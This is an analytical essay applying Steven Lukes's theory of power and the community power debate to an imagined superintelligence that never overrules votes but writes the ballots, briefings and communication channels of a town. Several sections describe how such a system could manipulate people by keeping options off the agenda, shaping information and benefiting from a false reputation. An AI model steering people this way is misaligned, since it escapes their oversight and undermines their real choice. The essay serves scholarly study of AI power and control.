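# Lukes's three dimensions of power and a superintelligence that never overrules anyone

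## What is being asked, and where does the theory of power come from?

In social and political theory, power usually means the ability to get others to comply or to significantly affect their interests. Theorists agree on little else, and one of their longest disputes is over how to recognise power when nobody visibly uses force. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British social theorist Steven Lukes sorted the answers into three views. On the one-dimensional view, power shows in who prevails when people openly disagree over a decision. The two-dimensional view adds the ability to keep issues from coming up for decision at all. The three-dimensional view adds the ability to shape what people believe and want, so that no disagreement arises.

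Lukes (2005), in *Power*, reprinted the 1974 text almost unaltered and added two chapters that correct some of it. A further preface, which Circus Bazaar published in 2025, restates the position. The three texts differ on points that are important later in this report, so any claim about what Lukes thinks needs a date.

Lukes had human rulers in mind, but his scheme is also relevant to an imagined superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. This superintelligence never overrules anyone, yet it arranges nearly everything that people choose among.

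### The system and the town

This report calls the imagined superintelligence "the system". The system never overrules anyone, meaning that it never reverses, blocks or replaces a choice that a person or group has made from the options available to them. If a council votes to close a road, the road closes, and if a patient refuses an operation, nobody operates. The system either leaves each human choice alone or carries it out.

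Although the system never overrules people's choices, it drafts their options and decides when and in what order people face them. It supplies the information people have when they choose. It also maintains the services that run in the meantime, the channels through which people hear from one another, and the arrangements that continue if they decide nothing.

The difficulty comes from a gap in the definition of overruling, which covers only choices people make "among the options before" them. If most people want something the system never listed as an option, they cannot choose it, so the system has no choice to reverse. It can leave out the popular option every time without breaking its rule. The case also leaves open whether the system means well and whether people end up better off than they would have been without it.

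In an invented example, a town of 903 adults has to decide what share of its public work, such as street repairs and record-keeping, machines should do. The scale runs from 0, where people do all of it, to 100, where machines do. The present share is 20. The median resident wants 40. The system judges 60 best, and the example leaves open whether it is right. The residents vote, and the system carries out whatever they decide. But the system also words the proposals, picks the polling day, writes the briefing that residents read beforehand and keeps the existing machines running.

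### Could it overrule, if it wanted to?

Two variants of the system need separate treatment. One could overrule but does not. In the town, it has the means to run the machines at 60 whatever the ballot says, and after each vote it leaves those means unused. The other variant cannot overrule: suppose that a human clerk holds the only switch that sets the machines' share, and that the system has no way round the clerk. (How anyone would build such a barrier against a superintelligence is a hard question. The variant takes it as solved.)

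Residents would notice no difference between the two towns, since every vote stands in both, but by Lukes's 2005 account the difference is large. He treats power there as a capacity that its holder may never use or need to use. Drawing on the philosopher Anthony Kenny, he describes two mistakes about this. The "exercise fallacy" is to equate power with its use, so that being powerful means winning. The "vehicle fallacy" is to equate power with the resources used to exercise it, such as money or weapons. His example of the second is the United States in Vietnam, which had military superiority but found that this was not the same as having power.

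The first point implies that a system able to impose 60 on the town has power over the residents before anybody votes. Under the second, impressive hardware does not prove this ability, so one would have to show that the system could get its way. Lukes also argues that people have more power when others anticipate their reaction or defer to them, so that they get the outcome they want without having to act. Residents who know that the system could impose 60 may take that into account when they vote.

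The system that cannot overrule has no such power in reserve. Any power it has over the residents must come entirely from drafting, timing, information and maintaining conditions. This makes it the harder test. The 1974 text is a poorer guide to the contrast between the two variants because, as Lukes later admitted, it dealt only with the exercise of power and left out power that is held but not used.

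### Power to and power over

English uses the word "power" for two ideas that Latin could distinguish. Lukes takes the distinction from Spinoza, who used *potentia* for the power of things in nature, including people, to exist and act, and *potestas* for being in another person's power. These are now called "power to" and "power over". A system that can plan a year of street repairs overnight plainly has a lot of "power to", but the dispute is about whether it has "power over" anyone.

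Some theorists define power without that second idea. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons tied it to authoritative decisions that further collective goals, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt to people's ability to act in concert. On Arendt's definition, the power in the town would belong to the residents acting together, and the system would share in it only while they supported it. In 1974 Lukes argued that such definitions reach reassuring results too easily, because they leave out what people study power to understand, which is how some secure the compliance of others by overcoming their opposition or heading it off. Everything Parsons and Arendt wanted to say about cooperation can still be said in other terms.

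By 2005 Lukes had come to treat "power over" as one kind of "power to". "Power over" is the ability to have others in one's power "by constraining their choices, thereby securing their compliance". Overruling people is one way to constrain their choices, but a body that writes the list of options also constrains them.

The three texts also differ on whether power must work against the interests of those subject to it. In 1974 Lukes said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. In 2005 he called this definition a mistake, because one can be powerful by advancing other people's interests. The 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar refers to securing compliance whether that works to people's advantage, to their disadvantage or neither. Only the 1974 definition would let a defender of a benevolent system deny that it exercises power without examining what it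 does.

### A quarrel about American cities

The three views grew out of the community power debate, which began with two books by sociologists. Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) described Atlanta under the name "Regional City". Hunter asked knowledgeable people to name those they thought powerful, then interviewed the people they named (Domhoff, 2007, *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*). He concluded that a small group, mostly from business, settled the city's policies and limited public discussion to subjects it approved. In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills made a similar claim about the whole country, arguing that the heads of the large corporations, the federal executive and the military formed a connected elite.

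Mills looked at who held the wealth and the commanding positions, rather than tracing who had won which decision. He thought the positions mattered more than the decisions, because people who hold them have power even when they decide nothing, and their failure to act often has greater consequences than their acts. His argument applies almost unchanged to the system.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, found the evidence inadequate. In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, he had already tried to define what such evidence would have to show. He proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". Someone who stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if every driver complies, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from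 its usual route does have power. Dahl limited the definition to relations among people, chiefly to keep the task manageable, and acknowledged that people use the word more broadly in everyday speech.

A year later, Dahl attacked the idea of a ruling elite in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). He observed that many people believe "they" run things, and that believers can put this claim in a form nobody could disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, believers can suppose that a hidden group rules from behind them. If that group does not rule either, they can suppose there is another one behind it. Dahl therefore set three conditions for a strict test: the supposed elite must be a well-defined group; there must be a fair sample of key decisions in which its preferences run against those of any other likely group; and its preferences must regularly prevail in those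 decisions. His study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found different people prevailing in each. This is why Dahl and his allies are called "pluralists".

Anyone who suspects the system should take the point about the hidden group seriously. They can always say that the system's influence lies deeper than anyone has looked, but such a suspicion is worth little until they say what evidence would count against it.

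Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought Dahl was right about the kind of rigour needed but looked for power in too few places. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argues that power has two faces, and that sociologists saw neither while political scientists saw only one. A footnote contrasts the two most clearly. In the familiar case, A openly takes part in a decision that harms B. In the other, A works to sustain values and rules of procedure that help keep certain issues out of public view. Where this succeeds best, no decision on any specific issue will reveal it. Bachrach and Baratz were not defending Hunter. Stone (2006), a political scientist who had restudied Atlanta, described their approach as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist.

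After criticism from the pluralists, Bachrach and Baratz conceded in their 1970 book that where nobody has a grievance, open or hidden, the researcher must presume that the consensus is genuine. Lukes's 1974 book starts from his rejection of this presumption. If power can produce contentment, then contentment is poor evidence that no power is at work. Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, had already asked in a Fascist prison how people come to consent to arrangements that exploit them. Dahl himself had conceded in 1958 that an elite might influence ideas so strongly as to create "a kind of false consensus", though he added that one would still need to examine concrete decisions to confirm it.

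Later research on the cities has been more favorable to Hunter than the pluralists were. Domhoff reports that Stone's work on Atlanta, which used the pluralists' method among others, basically vindicated Hunter. Domhoff also restudied New Haven, using documents that Dahl had not had and Dahl's interviews, which Dahl shared with him. He found that landowners and developers held sway there too. Domhoff has taken a side in this dispute for decades. Still, the Atlanta result counts against the view that studying decisions can only lead to pluralist conclusions, which Bachrach and Baratz came close to stating. Lukes rejected that view in 1974, and he seems to have been right.

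### The three views side by side

The 1974 text compares the views in a table, which Lukes kept in 2005. In slightly plainer words it runs as follows.

| | One-dimensional view | Two-dimensional view | Three-dimensional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with | Dahl and the pluralists | Bachrach and Baratz | Lukes |
| Attitude to studying behaviour | Makes it the focus | Criticises that focus, with qualifications | Criticises that focus outright |
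| Where to look | Decisions | Decisions and nondecisions | Decisions and control over the political agenda, not necessarily through decisions |
| Which issues | Key issues | Issues and potential issues | Issues and potential issues |
| Kind of conflict | Observable and open | Observable, open or covert | Observable (open or covert), and latent |
| Kind of interests | Subjective: the policy preferences people show by taking part in politics | Subjective: policy preferences or grievances | Subjective and real |

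A nondecision is a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. "Real interests" are what people would want if they could choose free of the power in question. A conflict is latent when the interests of the powerful contradict the real interests of others, who may not be aware of it. In the town, residents who campaign for a share of 30 against neighbours who want 50 are in open conflict. If some residents grumble that ownership of the machines is never on the ballot, the conflict is covert. It would be latent if everyone had come to like 60 but would have wanted something else if the system had not influenced them.

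The last row is more political than it appears, because Lukes links each view of power to a political outlook. A liberal takes people's wants as they are, and a reformist looks for wants that the political system fails to take into account. A radical holds that the wants may themselves be the product of a system that works against the people who have them. Lukes accepts that the choice among the three views cannot be politically neutral.

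Baldwin makes a good objection to the first column. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, he argues that the label "one-dimensional" is unfair to Dahl. *Who Governs?* discusses instances of all three kinds of power, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of its six measures of influence. Dahl also once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Lukes acknowledged in 1974 that *Who Governs?* was subtler than Dahl's statements about method. Baldwin notes that Lukes later granted that Dahl's 1957 definition also covers the second and third dimensions, but maintained that it was too broad to have guided the research in New Haven.

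It seems best to read the columns as three ways of detecting power, and to keep Dahl's definition separate from the first. A method that detects power by identifying who wins open conflicts may miss a system that never enters one. But Dahl's question about the policeman, whether the traffic would have gone the same way without him, still applies to such a system.

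## Can it have power over decisions if it never overrides one?

Dahl's question about the policeman applies to the town with little change. Suppose the residents would have settled on 40 if left to write their own proposal. The system puts 55 on the ballot against the present share of 20, and they approve it because 55 is closer to 40 than 20 is. The system has got them to do something they would not otherwise have done, so by the 1957 definition it has power over them, although it overruled nobody. If they would have arrived at 55 without it, it has no power over them on this vote.

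The definition doesn't require anyone to lose a dispute. But Dahl looked for disputes when he measured power in New Haven, which makes his method much harder to apply to the system.

### Counting wins in New Haven

For each decision, Dahl identified who had initiated the option that passed, who had vetoed someone else's option, and who had proposed an option that failed. He counted the first two as successes and the third as a defeat. He considered the people with the largest share of all successes the most influential.

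Suppose the town has held ten votes, all on proposals that the system wrote, and the residents approved seven and rejected three. Dahl's tally would look like this:

| | The system | The residents |
|---|---|---|
| Initiated an option that passed | 7 | 0 |
| Vetoed somebody else's option | 0 | 3 |
| Initiated an option that failed | 3 | 0 |

The system has the highest possible score in the top row, because it initiated every measure the town adopted. Yet it never defeated an opponent. It vetoed nothing and campaigned for nothing, and residents who lost a vote lost to other residents. Counting successes as Dahl did gives it seven out of ten. The bottom row also gives it the most defeats of anyone in town, because nobody else proposed anything that could fail.

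In 1958 Dahl set a rule that might seem to settle the matter, requiring that a key issue involve "actual disagreement" between two or more groups. His ally Nelson Polsby explained that direct conflict is the nearest thing to an experiment on who can affect outcomes. If a supposed elite wants what everyone else wants, getting its way is no evidence of power.

The rule does not help here. The residents disagree about the machines, so the issue qualifies, but the system is not a party to their disagreement and has never said that it thinks 60 is best. Even if it had, a vote for 55 would count as a defeat for the system, although 55 is fifteen points above what the residents would have chosen by themselves. The tally would mislead because it counts wins and losses and does not measure how far a decision moved.

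Dahl saw part of the problem. Lukes noted in 1974 that *Who Governs?* offers a "rough test" of influence that includes initiating a policy where "no opposition appears". By this test the system has a great deal of influence, but so does a town clerk who types up whatever the council already has in mind. Initiating a policy unopposed is evidence of power only if a different drafter would have produced a different result. Finding that out requires returning to the definition and asking what would otherwise have happened.

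### Ability that nobody uses

The tally would be the same whether or not the system could impose 60 by force. Dahl's 1957 article is ambiguous about whether that ability matters. He wrote that A has power to the extent that he "can get" B to do something, but a little later he wrote that the relation seems to involve "a successful attempt". An unused ability to overrule fits the first description but not the second, since the system has made no attempt. The New Haven research followed the second, which is the "exercise fallacy" that Lukes later found in the pluralists' work.

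In the chapters he added in 2005, Lukes also described four ways in which one agent's power can exceed another's: it can cover more issues, hold up in a wider range of circumstances, have important effects that the agent did not intend, or work without the agent having to do anything. The system drafts proposals on nearly everything, so its power covers many issues in both variants. The variants differ in how much that power depends on circumstances. A system that relies on drafting got 55 through because the residents happened to want 40, an ability Lukes calls "context-bound". A system that can impose a share will get it whatever the residents want, which he calls "context-transcending".

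Lukes reasons that power increases as its holder does less, because having to act is a disadvantage. He also counts some failures to act as exercises of power, as with U.S. Steel in Gary, Indiana. He uses the political scientist Carl Friedrich's term "rule of anticipated reactions" for the power that comes from other people anticipating one's reaction. For example, writers under an authoritarian regime censor themselves, so the censor doesn't need to cut anything.

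In the town, this kind of power depends on what the residents believe. If they do not know that the system could impose 60, its ability to do so does not influence their votes. Lukes adds that people can fear a reaction that would never come. In the town with the clerk and the switch, residents might defer to the system because they wrongly believe it could get round the clerk. A system unable to overrule anyone may therefore gain influence from a false reputation, as well as from its drafting, timing, information and upkeep of services. Since it supplies the town's information, it is well placed to correct the error or leave it alone.

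Lukes points out that much inactive power is left over from past coercion. In the 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, he suggests that a dormant threat may secure compliance only if somebody carries it out from time to time. The system has never carried one out. On that account, the residents' fear of being overruled should fade as one vote after another stands, and this form of influence over them should fade too, even though the system would be as able as ever to impose 60.

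By the same rule, the residents also have some power over the system. It proposes 55 rather than 60 because it expects them to reject anything much higher, so their ability to refuse shapes the proposal before they read it.

### Powerful, or only lucky?

Getting what you want is weak evidence of power, because it may happen without any effort. The political philosopher Brian Barry built a set of definitions on this point, which *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes and discusses. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. The two add up to your chance of success when you try. Power is distinct from both, and depends on how many unfavourable combinations of other people's preferences you would be decisive against, that is, on how much opposition you could overcome.

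The table below applies this to a system that wants the machines' share to be at least 50. The example uses invented probabilities and assumes that nothing the system does changes what the residents want.

| Median resident wants | Luck: chance of 50 or more if the system does nothing | Decisiveness if it can only draft | Decisiveness if it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
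| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

When the residents want 60 anyway, the system is not decisive in either variant, and a researcher who visited the town only in those years would see no difference between the two. Drafting helps the system when residents want 40, but not when they want 10, because they would then rather keep the present 20 than accept anything higher. The system that can impose a share is decisive in both cases, so it has more power on Barry's definition, even though it has never used that ability.

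The same test applies to the residents. Suppose the system chooses to put 40 on the ballot every year, and the residents vote for it and get exactly what the median resident wants. That result depends on what the system prefers, so it doesn't show that the residents are powerful. If the system came to prefer 60 and offered 55, they could choose only between 55 and keeping 20. In the town with the clerk, they have real power to refuse a proposal, and the rest of their success is luck. In the other town, even their refusals stand only because the system lets them.

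In Barry's own example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. Lukes and Haglund add the Taliban, who were lucky in this sense until their interests were no longer compatible enough with American ones.

One might say that the system, too, is merely lucky, and the political theorist Keith Dowding's concept of "systematic luck" might support this. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding 2003) defended the concept, which applies to groups that get what they want without acting because of the way society is organised. His main example is capitalists, who seldom need to intervene because elections and short time horizons keep governments from moving to a socialist economy. According to Dowding, the merely lucky differ from the powerful in that they will be unable to respond when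 somebody challenges their interests.

Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their normal business. They argue that winning a lottery once is luck, but when what society produces regularly matches a group's interests, the pattern needs an explanation, and calling it luck doesn't provide one. Barry (2002), in *Capitalists Rule OK?*, also rejected Dowding's use of luck, arguing that the reasons for denying that owners of capital have power over governments would equally justify denying that voters do, or that consumers have power over producers. Dowding replied that his definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and give empirical research a better foundation.

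Lukes and Haglund seem right to reject the word "luck" here. A system that drafts the proposals and maintains the conditions under which people vote on them is not lucky when those proposals pass. Dowding's test is still worth keeping, which is to wait until the residents want something different and see whether the outcome follows their wishes or the system's.

He is also right to warn against assuming that whenever people fail to get what they want, somebody must be stopping them. Perhaps 40 never reaches the ballot because organising 903 people is tedious and each of them leaves it to the others. Lukes and Haglund accept that this happens, but point out that powerful parties can affect how hard it is to organise, as American employers do when they punish workers for trying to form a union. The system runs the channels the residents use to hear from one another, so one would have to know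 how it runs them before attributing the failure to the residents' inertia.

### A master who leaves people alone

Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, goes further than saying that unused ability is power. It claims that an ability to interfere in people's choices takes away their freedom even if it is never used. The philosopher Philip Pettit, the theory's best-known modern defender, holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the interferer can choose it at will and nothing forces that choice to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them.

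*Digital Domination* (2025) uses the common example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could do so at any moment. The slave is still unfree. In a contrasting example from the same work, I take a seat on the Metro without knowing that it is the favourite of someone who boards a few stops later. I interfere with her plans, but I do her no injustice.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) applied Pettit's account to superintelligence. He started from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, that if we are lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Much work on AI safety is about how to ensure that such machines would be friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not be enough, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. A superintelligence that could interfere in our choices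 without regard to our interests would dominate us even if it never wished to interfere.

Sparrow considers a machine much like the system, one that asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations and carries out the result. He accepts that AI can serve people this way, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The powerful must give reasons that people accept, and people must be able to restrain them if they do not. For governments, the final restraint is citizens' ability to overthrow them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt. So even a machine guaranteed never to want to harm us would leave us unfree, because it could harm us if it wanted to.

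If Sparrow is right, the system that could impose 60 dominates the residents before the first vote, and he expects them to notice. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks that people living beside a superintelligence would fail this test and would pander to the machine in case it turned against them, as dogs and cats pander to the people who feed them.

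The older view is that only interference reduces freedom. *Digital Domination* cites the philosopher Ian Carter among its defenders. Carter counts likely interference as well as actual interference. A slave who has to flatter his master to be left alone has already lost some freedom, because he cannot both speak his mind and be left alone. But if interference is certain not to happen, and nobody has to do anything to prevent it, no freedom is lost. If the residents know that the system will let every vote stand, whether or not they are polite to it, then on Carter's view they are as free as they would be if it could not overrule them.

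Republicans reply that people are free only if they would remain free if those with power over them changed their minds. As Lukes puts it in the 2025 preface, the doors must be open and the doorkeepers restrained. Also, although the example stipulates that the system never overrules anyone, the residents know only that their votes have stood so far.

Carter may be right about freedom, and the republicans' answer will not persuade someone who sees no loss of freedom in a danger that never comes about. But this would not show that the system lacks power. On Lukes's 2005 view, the capacity to override decisions is already power, whether or not it makes anyone less free.

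In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and asks whether that would be so bad. He observes that Sparrow's argument applies equally well to God, who could interfere with us despite being good and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck would give up the premise that we should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy every civilisation that might become a rival. In one version, its AI cannot act against human interests, and the plan goes ahead. In the other, the AI stops it. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the people in it have a master. He also notes that parents dominate their children, and few people would want to abolish parenthood.

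Luck defends a good master as acceptable but agrees with Sparrow that it is still a master. The defence also fits this system badly, because it relies on a dominator that intervenes when intervening is right, and this system never overrules anyone, even in an emergency. If the system could overrule people but never did, they would live under its power without the rescue that is supposed to make that power worth accepting. Its defenders would have to say that it can prevent disasters by drafting the options well, but that relies on another kind of power.

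### If it cannot overrule

Sparrow thinks a machine could leave people free, but only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He has three doubts about such a machine. With its desires limited this way, it might not be a genuine agent. People probably could not impose the limits on a superintelligence anyway. And if its idea of human interests were permanently fixed, it might keep serving that idea after people's own had changed.

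Morgan Luck answers the doubt about agency well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet nobody thinks this makes them any less agents. The doubt does not arise in the town, because a clerk with a switch stops the system without limiting what it can want.

The doubt about whether people could impose the limits is more serious. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers why a superintelligence might stay within limits set by people. It might value the limits. Its architecture might hold however intelligent it became, though nobody has shown how to achieve this. It might be too weak to break out, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. Rost leaves open that it might reason its way to accepting correction, in order to keep people's trust. A machine that stays within its limits because it values them,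 or because it has reasoned its way to them, could still overrule people, even though it does not. Only the undemonstrated architecture would produce a superintelligence that cannot overrule them, so if Rost is right, any real system would probably resemble the variant that Sparrow calls a master.

Suppose, though, that the barrier holds and the clerk's switch is secure. Whether the system still dominates the residents depends on what counts as interference. If interference means only blocking people's choices or punishing them, the switch has ended the domination. But for Pettit it covers manipulation as well as force and threats, and manipulation can include fixing an agenda or shaping people's beliefs by deception. The system can do both without touching the switch.

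It would still have to be able to do them arbitrarily, and Pettit's remedy for arbitrary power is that people can effectively contest it. The residents can vote a proposal down, but they have no comparable way to contest the choice of 55 over 40 as the figure to vote on, or the contents of the briefing. A formal right to do so might not be enough. Rost argues that a power to override means little to people who can't use it in practice, and that a large enough gap in ability can itself leave them unable to use it. Reforming the institutions would then not remove the domination, because they would not be its source. He adds that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled of roughly comparable intelligence, so it was never designed to cover what contesting a superintelligence would involve.

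## Is leaving a question off the agenda an exercise of power?

Suppose that after some years the machines' share of the town's work has reached 60. The residents still vote on street lighting, library hours and which records to keep, but never on whether people should take back some of the work. Most residents would still prefer 40 and would vote for it, but the system writes the ballots and has not included that question. The system has overruled nobody, and because there was no vote on the matter, Dahl's method has no winner to count.

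Bachrach and Baratz developed their theory to explain silences like this. They took its main idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "organization is the mobilization of bias". Any way of organising politics makes some conflicts easy to pursue in public and others hard. For instance, a council that meets on weekday mornings will hear more from retired people than from people with jobs, whatever the councillors intend. In their 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, which Lukes quotes at length, Bachrach and Baratz describe this bias as a set of values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that regularly benefits some people at the expense of others. They wrote that those who benefit are usually a minority, but that opponents of the Vietnam War had met a bias that favoured the majority.

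### What counts as a nondecision

Bachrach and Baratz changed their definition of nondecision-making between 1963 and 1970, and the change matters for the case of the town. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they described a situation in which prevailing values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the instruments of force keep grievances from becoming issues that call for a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. One of their examples was "Springdale", a small town that the sociologists Vidich and Bensman had studied. The school administrators there kept quiet about their grievances because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few professionals held leading posts. Nobody had made any decision about their complaints.

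Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision in 1970 as a decision that protects the decision-maker's own values or interests. Lukes explained in 1974 that they were answering critics who said nobody can observe something that does not happen. A decision can at least be observed. The missing ballot meets their 1963 definition if residents have a grievance and the town's procedures keep it from becoming an issue. To meet the 1970 definition, the system must also have decided to leave the question off the agenda, and the question must threaten something the system values.

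The 1970 book also lists the stages at which a demand for change can fail. Opponents can stifle it before anyone voices it, keep it covert, block it before it reaches the people who could decide, or wreck it while carrying out the decision. The system cannot use the last method, because it carries out whatever the residents choose, but it can use the others. A resident who wants to go back to 40 may think she is alone, because the system's channels never put her in touch with others who agree. She may complain to her neighbours but get no further. If she collects 200 signatures, the system can thank her without drafting anything.

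The system can give that last response only if petitioners have no right to a ballot. If they had that right, the system would break its own rule by refusing, because it would be blocking a choice they had made. A right of petition would therefore remove much of the system's agenda control, though the resident would still have to find 200 people.

### Where the system's acts belong

Bachrach and Baratz distinguished several methods of getting people to comply. In 1963 they used the word "power" only for getting compliance by threatening a severe loss. Lukes calls this "coercion" so that "power" can cover all of these methods, and the table below follows his usage.

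| Form of control | Why people go along | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | They fear a loss that someone has threatened | The system warns that street repairs will stop unless residents accept 60 |
| Influence | Something other than a threat or a reason moves them | Residents vote for 60 because they admire the system |
| Authority | They find the request, or the procedure behind it, reasonable by their own values | Residents vote for 60 because the briefing convinces them |
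| Force | They don't go along, and the other party gets its way regardless | The system runs the machines at 60 after a vote for 40 |
| Manipulation | They do not realise that anyone wants anything from them | Residents think that a ballot without 40 on it lists every possibility |

Bachrach and Baratz explained the differences between power, authority and force with a sentry who orders an approaching man to halt or be shot. If the man is a soldier who obeys sentries as a matter of course, the gun makes no difference and the sentry has authority. If the man charges the gate and the sentry kills him, the sentry has used force, which means the threat failed. If the man walks on because he wants to be shot, they argued, he has power over the sentry, who would face dishonour and prison if he did not fire.

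The system's rule against overruling excludes force, but it allows everything else in the table, including threats. Bachrach and Baratz also classed manipulation as a kind of force, reasoning that people who do not know what someone wants from them cannot choose whether to comply. That stretches the word "force", since the residents can still vote the proposal down. But they can't object to the absence of 40 if they never notice it.

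The 1963 paper is inconsistent about whether manipulation involves a conflict of values. According to the text it does, but a table on how white Southerners might respond to a court's desegregation order lists "no conflict of values" under manipulation, and gives the example of people who conform with little awareness that they are doing so. The text's account would fit residents who want 40 and the table's would fit those who have never thought about the matter, though in practice both groups would receive the same ballot.

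Authority is the hardest category to apply to the system, since residents would follow many of its suggestions because the advice seems reasonable. Following Carl Friedrich, Bachrach and Baratz held that a request has authority if someone could justify it by the listener's own values, even if nobody does. They considered authority the opposite of power. Listeners who wrongly believe that such a justification exists are deferring to "false" authority. For example, someone might let a policeman into the house because they assume he has good grounds. If they then discover that he has none, they will comply from then on only out of fear.

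A superintelligence's reasons for keeping the share at 60 might be excellent but too difficult for any resident to follow, a case that Bachrach and Baratz did not discuss. They wrote that authority offers little comfort to believers in democracy unless its reasoning is meaningful to a majority. By that standard, the system's advice would lack the authority that a democracy needs, however good it was. Patients often cannot follow a doctor's reasons either, but they can ask a second doctor, whereas the residents would need a second superintelligence and some reason to trust it more than the first.

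In 1974, Lukes counted authority as power wherever there is a conflict of interests, even a latent one. Advice that residents accept freely could therefore be an exercise of power for Lukes but not for Bachrach and Baratz.

### Gary and East Chicago

The political scientist Matthew Crenson studied inaction in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discussed in detail in 1974. Crenson asked why some American cities took up air pollution much later than others. He showed that pollution levels and the make-up of the population could not fully explain the difference, then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary. They had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago acted in 1949 and Gary not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted, whereas Gary had a strong party organisation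 and was dominated by US Steel, which had built the city.

US Steel kept the issue quiet largely by doing nothing. For a long time its reputation was enough to stop people from raising it. When activists did, executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but took no position. One activist later said that if only there had been a fight, "something might have been accomplished". Gary finally acted largely because the state or federal government threatened to, and even then the company influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action.

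Crenson then tested his explanation on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and its chances of becoming one also fell where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties usually reduced those chances too, because clean air is not the kind of specific benefit that party machines trade in. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved them. Issues also competed with one another, and cities concerned with business development tended to ignore dirty air.

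Comparing the two Indiana cities would prove little by itself, since they differed in party organisation as well as in the number of employers. The interviews help, but people with a reputation for power do not always have it. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, gave the example of Seattle, where a researcher had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen by reputation. Most of its leading members favoured a "right-to-work" law, which unions oppose, but were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed.

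Lukes also had to assume that Gary's residents would rather not be poisoned if they could have clean air and keep their jobs. In a city built by one steel company, people may well have doubted that they could have both. Their silence might then have been partly a deliberate trade-off. The company's power would still help explain it, because they would have been anticipating the company's reaction, but it would be harder to say that they wanted somebody to raise the issue.

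The system's silence is more effective than US Steel's. Gary could have drafted an ordinance at any time, so the company depended on what people expected it to do. The system alone writes the town's ballots, so a question it does not raise never comes up, even if nobody fears the system.

Lukes uses the term "double non-event" for an omission that results in something else not happening. He argues that the omission can still be a cause if we can say what the missing act would have led to. We can say that about the town, because a ballot offering 40 against 60 would have passed. Crenson's design also suggests checking this by comparing the town with a second one that has similar residents and machines, but where a human clerk puts the share to a vote every year. If the second town goes back to 40 while the first stays at 60, the missing ballot is a likely explanation.

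### Who picks the non-events?

Dahl's allies thought that research on questions kept off the agenda was hopeless. Polsby argued that for every event, infinitely many others did not happen, so somebody has to choose the ones that matter. He was willing to study outcomes that a significant number of people in the community had wanted but not obtained, but not outcomes that only an outside observer thought important. Wolfinger added that the concept could be adapted to any ideology. If a theory predicts that people left to themselves would demand something, and they don't demand it, he saw no way of telling whether power has stopped them or the theory is wrong.

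Wolfinger also complained that, under the 1970 definition, a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision every time he wins. He made fun of the examples from Bachrach and Baratz's research in Baltimore. They had counted a business association's warm support for racial integration as a nondecision because it helped to keep middle-class and militant Black residents apart. Lukes thought their theory was a major advance, but he too found the Baltimore study thin.

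Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the theory confuses covert control, in which somebody keeps an issue off the agenda, with a bias that may not target anyone in particular. He also thought that the ordinary study of decisions could do everything the concept of nondecisions was meant to do. Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* that he contradicted himself by claiming both that the study of decisions could observe nondecisions and that they were non-events nobody could observe.

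Lukes first replied to the pluralists that power may be present even if it is hard to detect, which is true but shows only that such power is possible. His second reply is better. A researcher who claims that power has kept something from happening must show what people would otherwise have done and what prevented them. This test excludes most of the infinitely many non-events in Polsby's objection. For example, the system has never asked the residents whether to rename every street, and nobody minds. But a majority wants a lower share, and the system, which alone writes the ballots, has never offered it.

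The missing ballot therefore meets Polsby's own test of what is worth studying. But he expected the method Dahl used in New Haven to detect such wishes where people "explicitly pursued" them. The residents may want 40 but not pursue it because they have nowhere to take the demand.

Wolfinger seems right about the 1970 definition. If 55 beat 40 in an open vote, the supporters of 40 would have lost, and calling this a nondecision would erase the difference between the first dimension and the second. The term makes more sense for decisions that prevent people from choosing at all.

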